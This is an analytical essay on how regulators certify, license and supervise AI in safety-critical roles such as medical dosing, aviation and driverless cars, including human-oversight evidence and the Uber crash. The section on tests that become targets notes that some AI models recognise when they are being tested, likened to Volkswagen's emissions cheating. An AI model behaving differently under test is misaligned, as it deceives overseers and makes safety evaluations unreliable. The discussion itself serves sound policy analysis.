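Professional boards sometimes protect their members' incomes. North Carolina's dental board, run mostly by practising dentists, ordered people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth. Most of the complaints that prompted the orders were about the competitors' low prices, not harm to customers. In 2015 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the board was not immune from competition law.

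A financial motive is a reason to check the Utah board's argument, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Doctronic's results provide a partial check. Doctors wanted more information before 9% of the recommended renewals. This gives the board's worry only limited support, because in most of those cases a second doctor disagreed with the request for more information. Following patients for a year to see whose treatment should have changed would provide stronger evidence than either side's suspicions.

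#### The Cicero Institute's two-thirds rule

The Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, has a model bill for state legislatures that would make such restrictions harder to adopt. *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) creates a licence for companies that provide care through AI. New licensees start with a provisional licence, normally for at least two years. They get a full licence if their systems at least match human benchmarks and meet the other safety targets. The *Clinical AI Services Act* from ALEC, a group that circulates model bills to state legislators, follows the same scheme.

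A licensing official could not adopt a general rule that materially restricts what licensed AI may do, or that creates a new barrier to entry, without meeting two conditions:

- The official must publish findings that substantial evidence shows a risk to patients and that the rule is the least restrictive way to address it.
- At least two-thirds of an advisory board's voting members must approve the rule.

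Requiring findings is a sensible answer to protectionism. Illinois legislators would have had to explain why supervised chatbots were too dangerous, and North Carolina's dentists would have needed evidence of injuries. A court could then review those reasons.

The two-thirds rule is much harder to defend. The board has nine members, so a restriction needs six votes and four members can block it. Four seats go to licensed health professionals, one to a member of the public, and four to people with expertise in fields such as health technology, AI, ethics or patient safety. The governor can dismiss any member at will, and if the governor filled the last four seats with people from the AI industry, they could block any restriction, however strong the evidence. An earlier version, the Cicero Institute's *The AI Medical Services Act*, had an eleven-member board and required eight votes, so four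 members could block a restriction there too.

Suppose each of the nine members judges the evidence independently and is right 70% of the time. The table shows how often the board would make each kind of mistake:

| | Simple majority (five votes) | Two-thirds (six votes) |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to restrict a dangerous use | 10% | 27% |
| Restricts a safe use | 10% | 3% |

If dangerous and safe uses are equally common, the two-thirds rule does less harm overall only if wrongly restricting a safe use is at least 2.3 times as bad as failing to restrict a dangerous one. That could be true of acne creams in a county with no dermatologist, but it is unlikely for software that adjusts blood thinners. Real board members would influence each other, so the exact figures matter less than the direction of the change.

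The official could still suspend a dangerous product without the board's approval, an important safeguard that works best when one product is at fault. If ten licensed products used the same underlying model and it had a serious flaw, the natural response would be a general rule, which would need six votes. Raising a safety benchmark after a bad year could also need six votes.

Other parts of the bill also favour admission. If the official misses the deadline for a decision, usually 90 days, an applicant that swears it meets the safety and insurance requirements automatically receives a provisional licence for up to 90 days. This would stop a regulator from banning AI through delay. But an office with 40 applications and few staff could license products that nobody had examined.

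The bill would also weaken pilots like Nolla's by exempting some patients from limits on patient numbers. Patients who consent and have a doctor's referral would be exempt if they live in an officially designated shortage area or have a severe condition. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties lack enough primary care doctors in at least part of the county. A limit of 100 patients might therefore exclude few of the people who wanted the service, and the sickest could join before anyone knew how well it worked.

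A state could drop the two-thirds rule and still guard against protectionism by keeping the requirement for written findings and barring anyone with a financial stake from voting. The voting ban would cover both a dermatologist who might lose patients to Nolla and an investor in Nolla.

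## Certification by performance

Licensing treats clinical software like a practitioner. Most safety-critical software runs inside a machine, such as a drug pump, a car or an aircraft, and regulators assess it by certifying the machine or one of its functions. Performance-based certification usually takes seven steps:

1. The applicant defines the function and its operating conditions.
2. The applicant lists the hazards, meaning the ways in which the function could hurt someone.
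3. The regulator sets a tolerable rate for each hazard, with lower rates for worse injuries.
4. The applicant produces evidence that the system stays below those rates.
5. Someone who did not build the system reviews the evidence.
6. The operator and the developer monitor the system in service.
7. The regulator withdraws approval if the system exceeds the limits or the evidence turns out to be wrong.

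The applicant presents its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated operating conditions.

### A small safety case

Suppose a vendor wants approval for a pump that sets heparin doses for adults on one hospital's general wards. Every six hours, a machine-learning program chooses a dose from the patient's weight and latest blood test. A separate conventional program, the limiter, blocks any dose above a fixed maximum per kilogram. The regulator allows at most 10 serious overdoses per 100,000 doses. Underdosing is a separate hazard and needs its own argument.

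The vendor argues as follows:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The program proposes at most 100 serious overdoses per 100,000 doses | It proposed none in 3,000 old cases |
| The limiter misses at most 5% of serious overdoses | It blocked all 60 that testers tried |
| At most 5 serious overdoses per 100,000 doses reach a patient | 5% of 100 is 5 |

The first two figures come from the rule of three. Each has 95% confidence, so the vendor can be at least 90% confident that both hold.

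The reviewer then looks for a single fault that could make both programs fail, and finds that both read the patient's weight from the same record. If a nurse enters a 60 kg patient's weight in pounds, as 132, the program will choose about 2.2 times the right dose and the limiter will allow it. The old cases did not reveal this because the vendor had corrected the weights before testing. According to hospital records, such mistakes affect 20 doses in 100,000, which is twice the limit even if nothing else goes wrong.

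The vendor connects the limiter to a scale built into the bed, and tests show that this catches 99% of the wrong weights. That leaves 0.2 overdoses per 100,000 from wrong weights and 5.2 in total, so the reviewer accepts the case.

If the hospital gives 20,000 doses a year, the limit allows an average of two serious overdoses a year. A pump exactly at the limit would have less than a 2% chance of causing six or more in a year, so six would be a reasonable trigger for suspending approval. The regulator should still investigate the first overdose. If its cause is missing from the safety case, the safety argument may have failed long before the count reaches six.

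### Approving the outcome or the process

A regulator can approve a system based on its measured outcomes. For example, it can set the distance within which a car must stop and leave brake design to the manufacturer. A regulator can also approve a system based on process, by examining how the developer built it, including how the developer wrote requirements, checked code and recorded faults. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that process evidence shows which steps a company took but not what resulted, and proposes independent certification of real-world outcomes.

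Their proposal works where outcomes are common enough to count. Aviation regulators rely on process because no test could run long enough to confirm their target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours.

The aviation software standard, DO-178C, has five levels of rigour. At the highest, for software whose failure could destroy an aircraft, engineers must trace every system requirement through two sets of more detailed requirements to the source code and its tests. They must also trace each piece of code back to a requirement. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), code with no requirement behind it counts against the applicant even if it works correctly.

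Suppose software is required to sound a warning if an aircraft descends below 500 feet with its wheels up. A reviewer can find the lines of code that do this and the tests that check them. If other lines silence the warning at high speed and no requirement covers this, the developer must justify or remove them. The review makes unintended behaviour much less likely, though it doesn't produce a failure rate.

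This kind of review fails for a neural network that recognises runways, because none of the network's millions of learned parameters corresponds to a requirement. Zietsman quotes a study for EASA that describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". Zietsman adds that some models' outputs are partly random. Developers can largely remove that randomness, but a network that always gives the same output for the same input still can't be traced to its requirements.

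The standards body EUROCAE has been writing an aviation standard for machine learning, ED-324, with a target date of December 2026. Under it, engineers would trace a model to its training data instead of tracing code to requirements, and would set statistical limits on the model's performance. This is workable for a runway detector that is allowed to miss one runway in 1,000 because another system will catch the error. It doesn't give engineers a way to show that a system will fail no more than once in a billion hours.

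The National Academies committee thinks existing methods for safety software are adequate for some kinds of machine learning but may not be for generative AI. It wants regulators to rely less on investigating accidents and to make manufacturers demonstrate sufficient safety before "broad use". That wording would still allow the limited use that produces evidence. The committee also suggests reviewing early deployments much as American institutional review boards review research on people. Such a board could check a plan to test driverless cars among pedestrians who never agreed to take part.

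### Three regimes in December 2026

#### European aviation

EASA's rules on AI trustworthiness are still a proposal. The agency published a general framework in November 2025, and the public comment period closed in March 2026. In September it had not yet published its responses to the comments, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular parts of aviation.

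The first proposal covers AI that assists or works with people. In June 2026, EASA also published draft guidance on more advanced automation, in which people intervene little or not at all during operation.

In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) advises them to ask applicants what the system should not be used for and whether the tests include abnormal and extreme conditions. The evidence should increase with the risk and with how heavily people rely on the system. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it should be qualified if staff rely on that output unchecked. This is a sensible way to limit paperwork, though it gives applicants a reason to exaggerate how carefully people check the output.

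#### Automated driving

The UN forum that sets vehicle standards adopted rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they were expected to take effect in about a month. But the binding version is still a draft, of which the United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July. It will be adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

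The binding UN regulation on automated driving systems is for places such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. A parallel text is a non-binding template for countries including the United States and China, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). American manufacturers certify their own cars, and the regulator looks for problems afterwards. As *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) describes, the risks differ because type approval depends heavily on honest test records before sale, while self-certification depends on good reports of failures after it.

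Under the UN rules, a manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It has to submit a safety case, pass an audit of its safety management, and test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads. It must also record safety data and report significant events once the cars are in use.

The rules contain no single performance measure that a car must meet, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs. So although the rules state an outcome, the reviewer mostly examines the safety management process and the argument that the car is safe.

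Manufacturers may also be largely free to define the human driver against whom their cars are judged. Under a proposed amendment to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they would explain how they apply the concept, and no approach would be presumed better than another. One company might use the crash rate of sober drivers and another a computer model of how quickly an attentive driver brakes, so a car could pass one comparison and fail the other. Countries that apply the binding rules recognise each other's approvals, so a lenient decision in one country could put the car on roads in many. Publishing each company's definition would at least let other authorities challenge it.

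#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act prohibits some practices outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring, but none of its prohibitions bars AI as a class from a safety-critical role. AI used in medical devices and critical infrastructure falls under the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so the EU has generally chosen certification over categorical bars in these areas.

An amending law came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates:

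- From 2 December 2027, the rules apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure.
- From 2 August 2028, they apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, but aviation keeps its own certification bodies.

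The amending law also banned AI that produces non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. A system intended to produce such material is banned whatever its safeguards. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a general image generator is banned only if it foreseeably produces such material and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. This second rule works more like a performance standard than a categorical bar, because a developer can comply by showing that its safeguards work.

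The new law narrows the definition of a "safety component", one of the main grounds for classifying an AI system as high-risk. The AI's intended purpose must be to prevent or reduce a danger, and the provider determines that purpose. A provider might therefore describe a safety function as a convenience. White & Case, however, reads the law as exempting software that assists users or improves performance only if its failure would create no danger.

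Classifying an AI system as high-risk doesn't guarantee an outside review. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products against agreed standards. Adding high-risk AI to such a product does not by itself require a third-party assessment, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

### Updates and re-approval

An approval can become outdated even if the software doesn't change. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the AI Act assumes a system has clear boundaries when it is deployed and fairly stable risks afterwards. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a small vending business. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation. A similar change of setting could invalidate the evidence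 for a hospital system, so approval of the heparin pump for general wards should not extend to intensive care just because the software is identical.

Aviation has a useful rule for deciding when a change requires new approval. It comes from DO-330, the standard for tools that engineers use to build and check aircraft software. Zietsman describes three cases:

- If the tool and its use are unchanged, the approval carries over.
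- If only the environment has changed, the applicant must show that the new one is equivalent.
- If the tool has changed, the applicant must work out which parts of the old approval still hold and renew the rest.

The size of a change does not determine whether the approval still holds. A new screen design for the heparin pump might involve thousands of lines of code without affecting any dose, while changing one number in the limiter could endanger every patient. The applicant must prove that the approval should still hold, or it lapses.

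The rule is more demanding for machine learning than for ordinary software. An engineer can often show that new screen code doesn't affect the dose calculation. But if the vendor retrains its model on 500 more patients, any dose might change, including doses for patients unlike those 500. The vendor would usually have to repeat all the tests of the model, though not necessarily those of the limiter.

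The FDA reduces this burden by approving some changes to medical devices in advance. Under a "predetermined change control plan", the manufacturer specifies the kinds of change it expects to make, how it will test them and what results would require a new application. The heparin vendor's plan might allow retraining every three months on adult patients if the new version passes a fixed set of tests. Using the pump for children would fall outside the plan.

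The plan should compare each version with the one the regulator originally approved. If the plan instead allowed each update to be 2% worse than the one before, the twelfth could be 27% worse than the original. The plan should also require fresh test cases, since a vendor that reuses the same ones may gradually fit its model to them.

### When regulators depend on developers

In the United States, the FAA delegates much certification work to manufacturers' employees, who usually know the aircraft better than FAA staff do. Critics of this arrangement often cite the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, false readings from one sensor led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

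During flight testing, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail in one step, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a fault, so its analysis underestimated the danger.

MCAS did broadly what its requirements specified, so tracing code to requirements would not have prevented the crashes. The main errors were in the requirements and the hazard analysis. A reviewer needed to know that MCAS relied on one sensor and had become much more powerful, but didn't need Boeing's expertise to ask what would happen if that sensor failed. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about such systems and gave the FAA the power to approve the manufacturers' employees who act on the agency's behalf.

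AI regulators face the same dependence. The group that helped EASA draft its AI proposal included Boeing, Thales and Amazon as well as the FAA, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. Excluding companies would deprive regulators of people who know how the systems fail, but companies that help write a standard may favour tests their products can pass. Gardhouse and colleagues say that governments struggle to pay for the expertise needed to oversee AI agents. A regulator could use application fees to hire assessors itself, so that the developer neither chooses nor pays them directly. It could also keep its own test cases, which take less expertise to run than a full review of the model.

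### Tests that become targets

Developers try to pass whatever test a regulator sets. This does no harm if the only way to pass is to make the product safer, as with a properly run test of stopping distance, but it is dangerous if a product can pass without becoming safer. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and to turn on their full pollution controls only then. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Some AI models already recognise tests, though nobody programmed them to.

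In 2024 Toyota and other Japanese carmakers admitted irregularities in certification tests. Since April 2026, Japan has also tested samples of production vehicles after approval, according to *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain*. Sampling can reveal a car that differs from the approved type, but not software that complies only when it detects a test. Regulators need records from ordinary use to find such software, and the UN driving rules will require manufacturers to collect them.

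Papakonstantinou and colleagues raise a related worry, that companies will do no more than the minimum standard requires. They also point out that a company that documents a weakness gives evidence to regulators and people who might sue it, while a competitor that keeps quiet does not. Safety cases could make the problem worse, since a good one describes the system's weaknesses in detail. Requiring the same disclosures from every applicant would remove much of the advantage of keeping quiet, provided the regulator penalises anyone who leaves out a known fault.

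### Standards that nobody can meet

A certification requirement bars AI systems in practice if no applicant can produce the required evidence. EASA insists that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". That is reasonable as a limit on danger to passengers, but it could exclude every neural network if applicants had to prove the necessary failure rate by testing the network alone.

An applicant can sometimes avoid this by giving the network a smaller share of the responsibility. Suppose a function must fail dangerously less than once in a billion hours. A conventional monitor checks the network's output and switches to a simpler system when it finds an error. If the monitor misses no more than one error in a million, the network can make an error as often as once every 1,000 hours and the function will still meet the requirement. Testers could support that figure with 3,000 error-free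 hours instead of three billion. Engineers would certify the monitor by the traditional process, because they can read its code. The calculation fails if one fault can defeat both parts, as the wrong weight did in the heparin pump. Some functions also have no simpler system to fall back on.

If no such design is possible, the regulator should say so and call the standard a bar. It would then have to justify excluding the whole class, and applicants would not waste money on tests that could never lead to certification. A regulator that believes its standard is achievable should be able to describe the evidence it would accept.

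Regulators may also be responsible for the missing evidence. EU lawmakers postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules partly because the technical standards for complying with them were late. They could have kept new systems off the market until the standards were ready, but that would have barred products for a reason unrelated to their safety. The delay leaves AI in medical devices under existing device law until August 2028. The safety of this arrangement depends on how well the older law deals with faults peculiar to machine learning.

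## Human supervision in place of a bar

The most often proposed alternative to a ban is to let the AI system do the work under human supervision. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies that call for such oversight. He found that the policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, but that the evidence suggests people mostly cannot.

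Supervisors can do three quite different jobs:

- An approver decides on each act before it takes effect, like a pharmacist who confirms every heparin dose.
- A watcher lets the system act but can step in, like the safety driver in a self-driving test car.
- An auditor reviews a sample of decisions afterwards, as doctors do in the last stage of Utah's prescribing pilots.

A supervisor who approves each dose before it is given can stop the first bad one. Auditing doses afterward is too late for that, but it takes far less time and may reveal that bad doses are becoming more common.

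If supervision is to replace a bar on safety grounds, three premises have to hold:

1. The human notices the system's errors.
2. The human has the time and authority to act on them.
3. When the human overrules the system, the human is right more often than the system.

These premises matter less where the human is there to hold authority, as with nuclear launch.

### Noticing errors

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw the answer and citations of an AI assistant called CORA, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts also reveal what happened when CORA was wrong:

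| Doctor's final answer | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 577 | 31 |
| Wrong | 67 | 61 |

The doctors avoided only a third of CORA's errors. Citations made some errors more persuasive. Among doctors who started with the right answer, 23 of 25 kept it when they thought CORA's wrong answer had no supporting citation, but only 8 of 23 kept it when they thought there was one. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an older model, but a newer model that cites plausible sources for a wrong answer could mislead people in the same way.

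Pathologists did better in a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The software's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and only 12 of those met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting the software's error. The pathologists didn't necessarily catch the other 108 errors, because they might have got some of those cases wrong both with and without the software.

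Omissions are especially hard to notice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on cases adapted from real requests for specialist advice. The systems' advice could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A doctor who checks a treatment plan line by line can find a dangerous drug but can easily overlook a missing blood test. To notice the omission, the doctor has to work out what the plan should contain, which can take nearly as long as writing it.

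### Time to act, and the Uber crash

Approvers may have too little time because their employers give them too many cases. Human overseers are often "on a tight schedule", as Green put it in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025). Approvers also need authority, and a pharmacist whose manager complains about every delayed dose has less authority than the job officially carries.

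A human supervisor may have only seconds to intervene. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It detected that a collision was imminent with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second, in case of a false alarm, and to rely on the operator. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, which might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

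The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had the authority to act but was streaming a video and did not look up until about a second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

The NTSB treated this as more than one person's lapse. It wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and that they are less likely to notice a failure when failures are rare. A more reliable system can therefore have a less attentive supervisor. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew from two operators to one, and managers rarely reviewed the cabin videos that could have revealed phone use.

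The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019), and a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company (WAMC, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020 (BusinessLIVE, *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, 2023). She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

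*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can wrongly hold a human responsible when that person had limited control over an automated system. The human absorbs the blame much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Vasquez only partly fits this description, because she could have braked and should not have been watching a video. But Uber had relied on one person to do a job that people predictably do badly, and convicting her did nothing to make the next operator more attentive.

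Safety drivers prevent some crashes. In an earlier incident, an Uber safety driver took control to avoid a head-on collision, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

### Whether the human's corrections help

The broadest evidence on the third premise is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's (2024) review of 106 experiments. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone.

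People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. With photographs of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people reached 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

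Those experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so they all predate current models. Later trials with language models have had broadly similar results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians in which the median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points above the unaided group. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two further trials, from 2025 and 2026, in which AI help improved doctors' work, but doctors using AI still did not reliably beat the AI alone.

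Wu and colleagues used a more recent model, GPT-5.4, in a randomised study of 101 American physicians. Doctors with access to it wrote better plans than doctors using conventional resources, but scored below leading models working alone. They often left out good advice the model had given them. If they had added all of that advice to their own plans, they would have scored higher than GPT-5.4 as they had used it, so their own knowledge still added something.

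Nearly all this evidence comes from written cases, which may be a poor guide to what happens on a busy ward. One trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign in doctors' notes that they were simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that the doctors would have caught the chatbot's mistakes.

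The CORA figures show that a supervisor can make a good system's results worse. CORA was right in 87.5% of cases, more often than the doctors who had its help. The doctors avoided 31 of its errors but reached a wrong answer in 67 cases where it was right.

Let e be the system's error rate, c the share of its errors that the supervisor corrects, and s the share of its correct outputs that the supervisor spoils. Supervision reduces the number of errors only if

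ec > (1 − e)s.

With CORA, the system erred 12.5% of the time and the supervisor corrected 34% of those errors, so supervision could reduce total errors only if the supervisor spoiled fewer than 4.8% of the correct outputs. The supervisor spoiled 10.4%, so supervision increased total errors. If a system erred only 1% of the time and its supervisor still corrected 34% of the errors, supervision would reduce total errors only if the supervisor spoiled fewer than about 1 in 300 correct outputs.

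The formula treats all errors as equally bad. But a pharmacist who needlessly cuts 67 doses by a tenth and stops 31 tenfold overdoses does far more good than harm. A hospital should therefore weight each correction by the harm it prevents and each mistaken change by the harm it causes.

### Losing the skill to supervise

People who rely on AI may lose the skill they need to check it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in Poland of 19 doctors experienced in colonoscopy, before and after their clinics introduced software that highlights growths. In colonoscopies done without the software, the share in which the doctors found an adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% after. The study covered only the three months before and the three months after, so a change in the mix of patients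 could explain some of the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used similar software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before using it and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that chance could easily explain. A loss as large as the Polish estimate therefore looks unlikely for those doctors, but the trial included only six experienced doctors and measured a slightly different outcome.

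Skill loss is a plausible risk, but nobody has firmly established it. A hospital could check for it with little effort by having pharmacists set a few heparin doses each month before they see the doses the program proposes.

### Green's proposal

Green objects to ineffective oversight partly because it makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable. An agency can answer complaints by pointing to the person overseeing the algorithm, and the vendor can blame that person when something goes wrong. Green would require an agency to show that using the algorithm is appropriate and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would review this case before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

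This puts the burden of proof on whoever relies on supervision. An official's review would no longer exempt US hiring software from federal safeguards unless the agency showed that such reviews catch errors.

Green was writing about government algorithms, but his proposal suits safety-critical roles well because the evidence is fairly easy to collect. A hospital could hide 100 known wrong doses among the heparin program's real proposals and block any that a pharmacist approved from reaching a patient. If the pharmacists caught 80, their true catch rate would probably be between 71% and 87%. The hospital should also count the correct doses they rejected, and run the test on night shifts too.

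The planted errors have to be rare. If one dose in ten were wrong during the test and one in 1,000 afterwards, the pharmacists would be more alert during the test than in normal work. Continuing to plant errors after approval would reduce this difference, and might also keep the pharmacists attentive. Airport security services do much the same when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans.

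### When imperfect supervision is still the best choice

A supervisor who misses many errors may still be better than either a ban or no supervision. Take the heparin program with 20 serious bleeds or clots per 1,000 patients, compared with the average doctor's 24. If a pharmacist prevents ten of the program's 20 and causes three by changing good doses, the total falls to 13. If the pharmacist prevents only two and causes five, the total rises to 23, so supervision makes the program worse, but using the supervised program is still slightly safer than barring it.

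The trials give this argument considerable support as a case against a ban, since people with AI usually did better than people without it. Wu and colleagues also point out that delay harms people. Doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of their cases, more than following the advice of any model they tested. If a state had to show that nothing less restrictive than its ban would work, it would need evidence that supervision fails in that particular role.

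The trials give much less support for choosing supervision over unsupervised use, at least where the AI is already better than its supervisor. In those cases, the best argument for supervision is that a pharmacist might notice a rare fault that the tests missed. This argument weakens as the system's record grows.

### When supervision works as a bar

Effective supervision can take so long that nobody has a reason to use the system. If a doctor needs five minutes to set a heparin dose and a pharmacist needs four to check the program's proposal properly, the program saves one minute. A ten-second check would save far more time but catch far fewer errors.

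After the crash, Uber put two trained people in each test car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. These are sensible precautions for an experiment. But a robotaxi with two employees on board would cost more to run than an ordinary taxi, so a permanent rule requiring both employees would keep robotaxis off the road. A regulator that wants such a rule should have to justify it as it would justify barring robotaxis outright.

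Wu and colleagues argue that doctors cannot keep reviewing every AI recommendation as the volume grows, and that health systems are already moving from approval to auditing. A hospital could reduce the work without giving up approval entirely by having the pharmacist check only the 5% of doses furthest from the usual range. Each of those doses could get a proper review, but the pharmacist would miss a wrong dose within that range. A second AI could check the remaining doses. Wu and colleagues found that combining models from different companies worked better than having a model review its own advice, but only when a strong model did the final review.

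If a supervisor's changes do more harm than good, the hospital can restrict those changes without removing the supervisor. It could require a second pharmacist to agree before anyone overrides a dose, and have specialists compare the program's dose with the pharmacist's in a sample of disputed cases, without knowing which is which. If the specialists usually preferred the program's dose, the hospital would have good reason to stop pharmacists from changing doses alone, while still letting them pause a dose and ask for a review.
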